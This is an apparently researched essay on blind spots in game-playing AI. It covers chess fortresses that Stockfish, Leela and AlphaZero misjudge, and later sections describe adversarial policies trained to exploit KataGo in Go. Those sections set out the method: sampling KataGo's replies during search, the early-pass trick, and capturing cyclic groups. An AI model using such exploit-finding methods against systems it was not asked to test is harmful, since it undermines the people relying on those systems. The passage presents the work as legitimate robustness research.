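redandblack's *Constructing the Fortress* gives what may be the simplest example of a fortress. White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. The game is a draw if the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to the pawn's promotion square and Black's king can reach that corner.

Suppose the pawn is on the h-file and the bishop moves on light squares. The pawn promotes on h8, a dark square where Black's king already stands. White can't drive the king out, because the bishop can't attack dark squares, a pawn on the h-file attacks only squares on the g-file, and the two kings can't stand next to each other. If White takes away all the squares around the corner, Black has no legal move and the game ends in stalemate, which is also a draw.

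An engine that counts only material scores this position at +4, three for the bishop and one for the pawn. The score stays at +4 after any bishop move that keeps the pawn and avoids stalemate, and after Black's king moves out of the corner or back into it. White always has another such bishop move, so a search returns +4 whether it looks two plies ahead or 20.

The same thing happens in any fortress that the evaluation function misjudges. Let e(s) be the evaluation of position s, and let V_d(s) be the score after a search of d plies. Then V₀(s) = e(s), and V_d(s) is the highest or lowest value of V_(d−1) among the positions one move away, depending on whose turn it is. If every position within d plies scores +7 and none of them ends the game, then V_d(s) = +7, and averaging the scores instead would give the same result. In a real win, the score eventually rises as captures, promotions or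 mate come within reach, but in a fortress they never do, and the score passed up the tree doesn't record the lack of progress.

A real engine can look up the bishop ending in a tablebase, since it has only four pieces. Most fortresses in practical play have too many pieces for that.

### Winning positions have the same problem

A flat score can also stop an engine from winning a position that really is won. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes this fault in Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated chess program of 2006. Without tablebases, Rybka gave every winning position with king and rook against king a score of 4.92 when it searched at least four plies but not deeply enough to find mate. Beginners learn to win this ending, but the identical scores gave Rybka no basis for choosing one winning position over another.

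Guid and Bratko had a version of Rybka play 100 games against a perfect defender, from positions where it could force mate in 16 moves. With a ten-ply search, it failed to win 19 of them within 50 moves. With a two-ply search, where the scores still varied, it won every game from randomly chosen positions. Later versions of Rybka no longer had this fault.

An evaluation function therefore has to show who is winning and give higher scores to positions closer to the win. Rybka identified the winning side perfectly in this ending, but its scores did not rise as the win got closer. A +7 score for a fortress wrongly shows one side winning, and the main clue to the error is that the score does not rise.

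### The fifty-move rule

The rules of chess contain their own measure of progress. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 plies. Stockfish keeps count and shrinks its evaluation as the count rises. A programmer who posts as syzygy quoted the line of source code in the forum thread *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (2025). In November 2025 it amounted to

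v ← v − v · c / 212,

where v is the evaluation and c is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. An evaluation of +7 shrinks like this:

| Plies since the last capture or pawn move | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +7.00 |
| 50 | +5.35 |
| 80 | +4.36 |
| 90 | +4.03 |
| 99 | +3.73 |

One ply before a draw under the fifty-move rule, the evaluation function still gives a winning score. But the search can detect the draw earlier, as Christopher Whittington pointed out in the thread. Once the count reaches 80 or 90, Stockfish needs only milliseconds to search to ply 100 and return 0.

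But it returns 0 only if the stronger side has no good way to restart the count. One spare pawn move resets c to zero and restores the full +7, and a search that finds such a move will report the restored score. A fortress can therefore keep a high score for a very long time if the attacker has several pawn moves left.

Stockfish's developers have adjusted this correction several times. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, made Stockfish reduce its endgame scores as the count rose, and reported that scores in fortresses dropped towards a draw. According to syzygy, the evaluation at one time shrank to zero at 100 plies. Automated tuning changed this to a reduction of about half, and later tuning left it there.

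Whittington objected that the formula gives the wrong answer at 100 plies, where the game is a draw. He suggested a curve that barely changes the score up to 60 plies and then falls increasingly fast to zero. Syzygy replied that the milder slope had done best in years of tuning, at least among straight lines, but agreed that this might mostly reflect its effect at low counts. In ordinary games, an engine may spend 20 or 30 plies slowly improving its position, and a steep penalty would make it hurry. Another programmer in the thread, Rasmus Althoff, doesn't change his engine's score for 40 quiet plies and then reduces it to 10% by ply 100. He called this a matter of style more than strength.

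An engine can also lose by avoiding a draw. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, beat Rybka in a three-minute game that Copeland describes in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*. Nakamura locked the position and then twice let Rybka win a rook for a less valuable piece. The rooks were of little use in the locked position, but Rybka scored its extra material as a winning advantage. As the fifty-move draw approached, it gave up a pawn to restart the count, which opened the position, and Nakamura won.

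The count also gets lost during the search. Engines store the scores of positions they have searched so that they don't have to search them again when a different order of moves leads to the same board. Stockfish's stored entries leave out the fifty-move count, so when a draw was only a few moves away, it could reuse a score from early in the quiet stretch. A code change recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848* (2020) stopped Stockfish from relying on stored scores when the count was close to 100. The developers didn't store the count itself because, according to the same log, doing so generally lowers the engine's Elo.

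### Two fortresses and a trapped rook

Leela built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish in game 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship Rapid. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Stockfish's score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw.

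Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to CF-240M, a transformer with 243 million parameters. In a transformer, every square can take in information directly from every other square. Without search, CF-240M gave Leela's side a 2.2% chance of winning, a 76.3% chance of drawing and a 21.5% chance of losing. It also gave a probability of 92.8% to Kg7, the only move that draws.

CF-240M's input includes the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. The network also learned from the results of about 500 million self-play games, so any game that ended in a fortress trained it to predict a draw. Despite these advantages, it put the chance of losing this drawn position at more than one in five. Monroe and Chalmers chose the position to illustrate a strength of their own network, so this example doesn't show how often such networks are right about fortresses.

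*Man and machine*, a chess column (McShane, 2025), describes the second game, played in April 2025. Stockfish, playing White, had an attack and a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and scored the position as practically a certain win. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen, and after Stockfish took it, White's queen and rooks had no way into Black's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for about 30 moves before giving up a rook on move 83, which McShane calls the only try. Leela's pieces still covered every square where the queen could enter, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish went on to win the match. According to McShane, human players could readily see that the position was a fortress.

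Arshak Petrosian threw away a won game in 1970 by steering into a fortress. Laszlo Hazai, playing Black, offered his queen, and Petrosian took it with a knight, then found that Black had a fortress. Guid and Bratko report that the leading programs of their day all made the same capture. After the capture, Rybka gave White an advantage of about 6.8 pawns, and this score varied by only 0.06 between depths of 2 and 20 plies. White could have won slowly by bringing the king and knight round to win a pawn on the a-file, but winning the queen looked better.

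A trapped piece can mislead an engine in the same way. If the opponent can capture it, a deep enough search will find the loss. But if it can neither escape nor be captured, the evaluation function may keep counting it at close to full value, and the search won't find a loss of material that corrects the score.

Monroe and Chalmers give an example from game 163 of the 21st Computer Chess Championship Rapid. Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and shut in a white rook on b3. Leela won, but Stockfish's score turned against White only several moves later, although it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn on b2 from the position before the push, so that the trap no longer worked, and compared CF-240M's outputs:

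| | With the b2 pawn | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Black wins | 40.3% | 17.1% |
| Draw | 54.1% | 77.7% |
| Black loses | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Probability of the pawn push | 37% | 4.8% |

Removing a white pawn improves Black's material balance, but it lowered the network's estimate of Black's chances. This is better evidence than a single good score because it shows that the network's output depended on whether the trap was possible.

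### Looking for scores that don't move

Guid and Bratko proposed detecting fortresses by searching a position at increasing depths and watching the scores of the best few moves. The scores should rise with depth in a won position but level off in a fortress, where several moves should also end up with nearly the same score because none of them achieves anything.

They tested this on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky, using Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini 1.5a. Both engines' scores levelled off in all 12 positions by a depth of 20 plies, though Houdini's fluctuated slightly.

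Scores can also level off in positions that only look like fortresses. Guid and Bratko give an example in which White can win by sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns. With normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend the first sacrifice at any depth up to 30 plies, and the moves it ranked highest had flat scores. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first at 17 plies. At shallower depths it scored worse than the alternatives, but only its score kept rising.

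Guid and Bratko therefore suggest treating a flat score as a reason to search every move and look for one whose score improves as the search deepens, even if it starts out behind. In this example, searching every move to 12 plies took less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. That is fast enough for analysing a single position, but too slow for an engine to repeat at millions of positions in a search. They left open whether the method would be practical inside an engine. Their 12 fortresses also can't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The test would be harder to apply with today's Stockfish, whose fifty-move correction lowers the score slightly as a search follows longer quiet lines.

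Guid and Bratko thought MCTS might be able to detect fortresses. In 2021, Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on a collection of fortresses and on variations he created by adding and removing pieces. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) summarises his results. Even the best network, with a million visits, didn't solve every position. Often the search hadn't explored the right move enough, and the results improved when Steingrimsson considered several of Leela's top moves and guided it through the stages of the solution. Sometimes Leela found the right move but still misjudged the position. He concluded that Leela had trouble generalising to these positions.

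Zahavy and colleagues ran a broader test on 53 positions, including fortresses from Guid and Bratko's paper, blocked positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, and variations on both. An engine had to give a score close to the true result. One of the engines was Crystal, a version of Stockfish with less aggressive pruning and added code for detecting fortresses. AlphaZero used searches of 1 million and 100 million simulations (rounds of MCTS), which took about as long as the other engines' searches.

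| Engine | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

Crystal had a clear lead over Stockfish 15 after two minutes, but after 20 minutes the difference was about one position. The detection code may have helped Crystal solve positions faster more than it helped it solve additional ones, but the pruning also changed, so the results can't be credited to either change alone. Crystal still misjudged about 22 of the 53 positions.

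### What Stockfish's tests reward

Stockfish's developers could have added code like Crystal's, but they judge changes by results in test games. Monroe and colleagues report that the project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. In each test, the new version plays the old one until the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

In February 2026, for example, Stockfish's developers tested a larger layer in its evaluation network (Stockfish, 2026). In fast games, they compared two hypotheses, a gain of 0 and a gain of 2 on a scale related to Elo. The test stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other (a log-likelihood ratio of ±2.94). The new version failed after 189,184 games, with 49,649 wins and 49,635 losses. In slower games, it passed with 9,833 wins and 9,509 losses out of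 37,902, a gain of about 3 Elo. It then went into the development version.

Fortress detection would have difficulty passing a test like this. If it saved half a point in one game in 1,000, it would gain about 0.35 Elo. With results as variable as those in the fast games above, distinguishing that gain from zero by two standard errors would take about 1.1 million games. If the extra code also slowed the search a little, the loss in the other 999 games could easily exceed the gain.

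The opponent in these games is another version of Stockfish, usually with the same blind spot, so it won't head for a fortress on purpose when defending. The tests may therefore underestimate how often the blind spot matters against Leela or a human who knows about it.

According to its release notes, Stockfish 18, dated 31 January 2026 (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026), evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", partly because it makes heavy use of correction history. When a search shows that an evaluation was too high or too low, the engine stores the difference and uses it to adjust the evaluations of similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure. The release notes give no figures for the improvement.

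Correction history suits fortresses because their pawn structure hardly changes. If a few lines reach a draw, the engine can lower its scores for many related positions without searching each one to the end. But it can store a correction only if the search score differs from the evaluation in some line, which doesn't happen when every line it reaches returns +7.

Since version 16.1, Stockfish had used a second, smaller network for positions with a large material imbalance, which include many fortresses. Version 19 removed it because it had been performing poorly in some positions. The change could affect how Stockfish evaluates fortresses, although the version 19 notes don't mention them.

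### A cheap omission or a deeper flaw

One view is that Stockfish misjudges fortresses because fixing this has never been worth the trouble. Programmers know several ways to detect fortresses, and Stockfish could include one if it gave up a little playing strength. The history of the fifty-move correction supports this view. The developers twice had a more accurate way to represent a lack of progress, first by shrinking the score to zero and then by storing the fifty-move count with each position, but both times they chose the version that won more games.

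The other view is that the problem lies in how engines judge positions. A person can see that no piece can get past a wall of pawns and conclude, without checking millions of lines, that no sequence of moves will help. Stockfish evaluates each position separately and combines the scores, so it has no step for reaching such a conclusion. On this view, a detector only adds a list of known patterns and will miss new kinds of fortress. The 22 or so positions that Crystal misjudged fit that prediction, though a better detector might have caught more of them.

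Leela built both of the fortresses that Stockfish misjudged in the games above, so some people who hold this view are wrong to add, as a general claim, that Leela does no better on fortresses. But the larger tests offer that claim some support. AlphaZero, which works much like Leela, got fewer of the 53 positions right than Stockfish 15 did, and Steingrimsson's Leela networks failed on some of his. People composed many of the 53 positions to confuse engines, whereas the two fortresses above arose from normal play, which is closer to what Leela trains on. A large network trained on game results can evidently learn to recognise some fortresses without any special code, but that doesn't mean it has learned the general argument for why a fortress is a draw.

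## Penrose's blocked positions

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding isn't a computation, and that this lets people understand why a blocked position is a draw in a way no computer could. He illustrated this with a chess position in the 1990s and another in 2017. Engines misjudged both, but only the first error led them to lose the game.

### The pawn wall

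In the 1990s position, each side has eight pawns, which lock together in a wall across the whole board. White's only other piece is a king. Black also has two rooks and a bishop, all stuck behind the wall. The bishop moves on light squares and every white pawn stands on a dark one, so the bishop can never capture a pawn.

White can draw by moving the king back and forth, but a white pawn can also take one of the black rooks. Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, explained that taking the rook loses because it opens a gap in the pawn wall that Black eventually breaks through. He added that most computers would take it anyway, since being one rook behind looks better than being two behind.

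Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, made this mistake. *Computer Judgment* (Whittington, 1995) quotes a newsgroup post that gives Penrose's account, in which Deep Thought, playing White, took the rook and lost where a beginner would have drawn. *Penrose's Triangles* (Plotnitsky, 1997) notes that Penrose's 1997 book describes two such problems that defeated Deep Thought.

The programmers in the newsgroup weren't impressed. Walter Ravenek's program Arthur already had code for such positions. The code looked for an unbroken chain of pawns, none of which the stronger side could capture, but Ravenek had switched it off because it slowed the evaluation and had little practical value. Another user reported that a program called Grandmaster Chess, running on a 33-megahertz Macintosh, chose a king move after about 80 minutes, with a score of +0.01. This is only one report, but it suggests that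 even an ordinary program of the time could find the draw.

Hartston thought that generalising would be harder for machines than detecting a wall. He replaced the white pawn on b4 with a bishop, which could also take the rook, and White would again lose by taking it. He wrote that a person who had seen the first position would have little difficulty with the second, but a program with a rule for blocked pawns would fail.

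### Three bishops on one colour

The 2017 position came from the newly founded Penrose Institute. According to ChessBase (2017), the institute invited readers to solve it and hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers. White, to move, has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an advantage of 29 pawns by the usual piece values.

Almost all of that material is useless. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are packed together on the left side of the board, where none of them can move. Only the bishops can, and all three are on dark squares. The draw follows in a few steps:

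1. White's four pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them.
2. The bishops can't check a king on a light square.
3. A king on a light square always has another light square to move to diagonally, so Black can never force White to move a pawn.
4. As long as White's pawns stay where they are, the rest of Black's pieces stay trapped.

White only has to avoid taking a rook or pushing the c6 pawn, which keeps Black's king shut in. The game then ends in a draw by repetition or under the fifty-move rule.

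The institute said that the three bishops forced a computer into a search beyond all the computing power on Earth. That may be true of the number of possible move sequences, but they keep leading back to the same positions. The three bishops can be placed on their 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways, and White's king has 25 free light squares, so there are at most 2,600 × 25 = 65,000 arrangements. H. G. Muller estimated that a program could build a tablebase for three bishops against a king in about a tenth of a second.

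Standard engines don't simplify the position in this way. ChessBase reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 ahead. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Dann Corbit ran two engines for ten minutes each. Houdini's score stayed at −25.03 from depth 18 to depth 48, while it searched 3.9 billion positions. Komodo 10's score fell from −28.89 at depth 14 to −32.94 at depth 38, then barely changed. Guid and Bratko's test identifies fortresses by scores that level off, so it would have missed this one at most of the depths Komodo reached.

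The errors depend partly on how many pieces can move. Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds when Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, removed two of the bishops, but not when he removed only one. Zahavy and colleagues saw the same pattern in a web version of Stockfish, which recognised the draw with one bishop but not with two. When they replaced the second bishop with three pawns, which are worth about the same, it recognised the draw again. Adding a fourth pawn brought the error back, so the amount of material seems to matter too.

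### A wrong score and a correct game

Both engines in Corbit's test chose a king move that draws, which required no understanding of the blockade because the alternatives lose quickly. At depth 15, Komodo found that taking one of the rooks allowed a forced mate in seven moves. Corbit concluded that every strong engine would misjudge the position and still draw it. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, recalls a similar game from 1978, in which the most powerful computer in the world scored its position as lost against a strong human master but held the draw by search alone.

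Penrose accepted this point. Futility Closet, a website that reprinted the puzzle, quotes him as saying that Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew "despite believing they had a likely win". He added that some programs set to a low skill level avoided repeating moves, gave away the bishops one by one, and eventually let White promote the pawn on c6.

The 2017 position is therefore a good test of an engine's score but a poor test of its play. Friedel preferred a study he had published in 1992, in which White is about eight pawns behind and has to sacrifice more material to draw. He said engines playing White choose the wrong plan and lose. The pawn wall also tests play, because White must not capture a rook that a search counting material would take.

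### What Penrose inferred

Penrose used the pawn wall to illustrate a broader claim about human insight. According to Plus' *Shadows of the Mind* (2001), he argued that mathematicians reach some conclusions through an insight that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce. He based this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He then looked for a physical process in the brain that could produce such insight, and proposed quantum effects inside nerve cells.

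Chess can't support the general claim, because the game is finite and a procedure that worked through every position would eventually get them all right, including both of Penrose's. His examples can show only that particular programs lacked a particular kind of reasoning. Times Higher Education's *On being 'dead-alive'* objects that Deep Thought, which had no concept of a pawn barrier, was a bad model for what machines could do.

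Muller described how a program could detect permanently trapped pieces. It would list the pieces that can't move and check what is blocking each one. If all the blockers are immobile too, the pieces are trapped for good, and the program can leave them out of the material count. White could still free Black's pieces in the 2017 position by taking a rook, but Black can't force this. Many engines already count how many moves each piece has, so Muller thought the check would add almost no computation. Evert, another programmer in the thread, thought any such check would lose more playing strength than it gained. Markoff, in the same thread, suggested training a neural network on positions from games that ended in a draw despite a high score.

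A hand-written check would settle this position, but Hartston asked whether a program can learn the idea from examples and apply it to a new wall. Zahavy and colleagues tested something similar.

### Starting self-play from the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues call the 53 positions in their engine comparison the Penrose set. It consists of the 2017 position with 16 variations, another blocked position by Penrose with 11 variations, and 24 other blocked positions and fortresses. An engine solves a position if its score after a search is within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. Zahavy and colleagues also collected 15 puzzles, the Challenge set, in which an engine has to find every move of a long solution.

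They suspected that AlphaZero failed on these positions because nothing like them had come up in its self-play. To test this, they trained a new version that began half of its games from the normal starting position and half from the puzzles. They didn't give it the solutions. It used the same learning method as before, and then searched each puzzle with a million simulations. They also tried three further changes, each added to the ones before:

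| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Half the games start from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Also start from later positions in the Challenge puzzles | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Also choose early moves more randomly | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Also vary the starting fifty-move count | 94.1% | 100% |

Starting games from the puzzles made by far the biggest difference. Self-play from a blocked position ends in a draw, and the value head learns to predict that result. The network could therefore represent the right answers, and ordinary trial and error was enough to find them. The later changes helped with solutions that self-play rarely found. However, starting from later positions in a puzzle also gives a partial hint, because those positions lie on the path to the solution.

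The 3.6% baseline is hard to interpret. In the comparison with other engines, a version of AlphaZero trained for longer scored 40.9% on the Penrose set with the same amount of search. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, since Zahavy and colleagues used a stricter tolerance of 0.1 in some tests. The set may have changed too, because 3.6% matches 2 positions out of 55 but no whole number out of 53. The improvement is large even when measured from 40.9%, but its exact size is unclear.

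AlphaZero's errors also differed from those of Fritz and Houdini. In the 2017 position, its value head predicted a win for White, which is 29 pawns behind in material. After a search, AlphaZero predicted a loss for White. An engine that only counted material would never predict that win, which looks more like an arbitrary output for a position far from anything in the network's training. The version trained on the puzzles predicted a draw both before and after the search.

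### Practice on one wall and a test on another

The 96.2% result is for positions AlphaZero had practised. To see whether it had learned something more general, Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17. When they split the set at random, so that the training positions usually included close variations of the test positions, it solved 15 of the 17. When they held out the 2017 position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of the 17, even though it had practised on Penrose's other position and many different blockades.

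Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a function that called every position a draw would score 87%, higher than any engine in the comparison, including Crystal with its fortress detection. On 17 of the positions chosen at random, it would typically get about 15 right, as many as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's result therefore doesn't show that it could tell a real blockade from one that can be broken.

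The other test, on the 2017 position and its variations, is more informative. Fifteen of its 17 positions are draws, as are 31 of the 36 training positions. AlphaZero could have scored 15 out of 17 by learning only that positions full of blocked pawns tend to be drawn, but it didn't learn even that crude rule in a form that carried over to the new pawn wall.

Zahavy and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero struggles to generalise to unfamiliar positions and to explore enough moves, but that neither problem is a fundamental barrier. Their experiments support the view that unfamiliarity is the main cause, since changing the starting positions removed nearly all the errors. But they also support Hartston's view that generalising is the harder problem. AlphaZero learned from practice about particular walls and very similar ones, while a person who follows the argument about trapped pieces can apply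 it to a wall they have never seen.

These results don't show how well current engines would do, because the newest engine in the comparison, Stockfish 15, is four major versions behind Stockfish 19.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues' main proposal was to train several AlphaZero players to play differently, hoping that a position unfamiliar to one would be more familiar to another. In their system, AZ_db, a single network plays as up to ten players, and an extra input specifies which one. Together, the players play the same total number of training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

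Player 0 is rewarded only for results. The others also get a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. For each move, this reward is

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′).

Here φ represents where the pieces stand after the move, ψ is the average of φ over the player's own games, and ψ′ is the same average for the teammate. The distance between the two averages is d, and the target distance is ℓ. The product φ · (ψ − ψ′) is high when the pieces are on squares the player uses more than the teammate does. The reward encourages such moves when d is below ℓ, is zero when d equals ℓ, and discourages them when d exceeds ℓ, so that players don't play badly just to be different.

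Every player runs its own search on each puzzle, and the team can then be scored in two ways. One counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, which requires knowing the answer. The other uses a fixed rule to pick one player based only on the search results. Zahavy and colleagues mainly used a rule that picks the lowest-scoring player among those whose scores are close to the highest, to guard against overestimates.

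The table gives the results with the longest training and 100 million simulations per position. It includes three larger sets: a test of strategic understanding (STS), hard puzzles from Lichess, and positions that computer-chess enthusiasts collected because they were difficult for engines (Hard Talkchess).

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player picked by the rule | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
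| STS | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

Between them, the players solved 29 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, compared with 24 for AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues report that these included two of the notoriously hard Penrose positions, which the players had never trained on. But the selection rule did no better than always using player 0. Diversity also helped much less than direct practice, which enabled AlphaZero to solve 51 of the 53 with shorter training and far less search.

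The gap between the last two columns arises because the rule can't check answers independently. It relies on the players' own scores, and in a blocked position a player can be confidently wrong. Suppose one player correctly scores a position as a draw and another scores it as a win for the side with more material. A rule that favours high scores picks the right player when the weaker side is to move, because a draw is the better result for that side, but picks the wrong player when the stronger side is to move. On the Challenge set, the gap was wider when each search had only a million simulations. At least one player solved 40.0% of the puzzles, but the rule picked a correct player only 17.8% of the time, less than the 28.9% that ordinary AlphaZero solved alone.

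A team also gets more attempts than a single player, so some of its extra solutions could be luck. Zahavy and colleagues checked this on the Lichess puzzles by letting player 0 search several times with different random choices. Teams of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of attempts, so diversity helped on those puzzles beyond the extra attempts.

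## Encircling groups in Go and the programs that lose them

People composed Penrose's positions and many other fortress puzzles with a particular engine weakness in mind. A program can look for weaknesses without knowing what they might be, by playing the same engine repeatedly and learning whatever wins. Game theorists call the best possible strategy against one fixed opponent a best response. An opponent's exploitability is how much more a best response wins against it than a player would win if both sides played perfectly.

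Nobody can compute a best response in Go, because that would require working through the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to approximate one against a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the exploiting program learned to reach crowded boards where a pass by AlphaZero would lose. In the example they describe, AlphaZero's value head scored the pass as a certain win. Search eventually lowered that score to 0.23, but by then it had visited the pass so many times that AlphaZero played it anyway. AlphaZero would have won under the scoring used between human players, who remove dead stones before counting.

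Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability alone is a poor measure of strength. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They differ in how hard the winning strategy is to learn. In chess, their method for training an exploiting program worked against an early version of AlphaZero but failed against versions with more training, probably because the exploiting program never won a game it could learn from.

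In a later version of this work, the Go exploiter won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures and estimates that this AlphaZero was between a top-300 human player and slightly better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether a program far beyond human strength would lose in the same way.

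### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns, so that it wouldn't copy KataGo. Ordinary MCTS uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which makes sense in self-play but would have prepared the adversary for an opponent like itself. The researchers therefore changed the search to sample KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy head. The rest of the search was ordinary MCTS with the adversary's own network.

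This search gives high scores to bad moves that KataGo is unlikely to punish. Suppose a move loses to one reply and wins against all the others, and KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%. Minimax scores the move at −1, but the adversary's search scores it at about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96.

The simulated KataGo plays without search, so it is weaker than a real opponent that searches. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo's search in full, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

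The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the latest KataGo, so it first trained against early versions, which KataGo's developers had published. It moved to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a set threshold. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers gradually increased the number of search visits KataGo used per move.

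### Passing too early

The first adversary trained against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

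The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go. A program scores the final board, and an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones border it. The scattered stones therefore prevent most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary still scores its corner.

This adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before passing, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points. If it passed next, it would lose by an average of 86 points.

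KataGo misjudged these positions under the rules in use, even if its judgment was right by human standards. Its network receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. The adversary's much smaller network judged the same positions well, predicting a win 98.6% of the time when the true rate was 98.8%. KataGo's error isn't a blind spot in the sense used here, though, because a few dozen visits are enough for the search to find that a second pass ends the game, which stops the exploit.

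Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early by adding a hard-coded rule. The patched version may pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory that its opponent can never take. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

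The patch created a new weakness in a standoff called a seki, where whoever plays first loses stones. The right move there is often to pass, which the patch forbids. An adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs and win.

### Capturing the loop

The researchers then repeated the attack from random weights against the patched KataGo. At first the adversary won by trapping large groups with few liberties. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lose both. This strategy worked only when KataGo wasn't searching.

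Later in training, the adversary switched to attacking cyclic groups. It places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a loop of stones. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it.

The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 visits, the patched version lost 95.7% of its games and the original lost 97.3%, so the patch didn't cause the losses. Wang and colleagues estimate that even with 512 visits, KataGo is more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human player.

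Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the at least 15,900 days KataGo needed. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but each game took a lot of computing power because KataGo was often searching deeply.

FAR AI published the record of a typical win over the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits, with analysis by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a square of four stones that would normally be dead. From move 74 it used those stones to help surround the black group that had enclosed them. Surrounding the group took more than 100 moves.

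Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and the number often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game, against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, it swung back and forth first:

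| Move | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the loop on move 273. The swings in evaluation came during a ko, a fight over a single stone in which each player must move elsewhere before recapturing. Some of the swings may have been correct, because the adversary also makes mistakes. In four of ten losses that Pelrine examined, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape.

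### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

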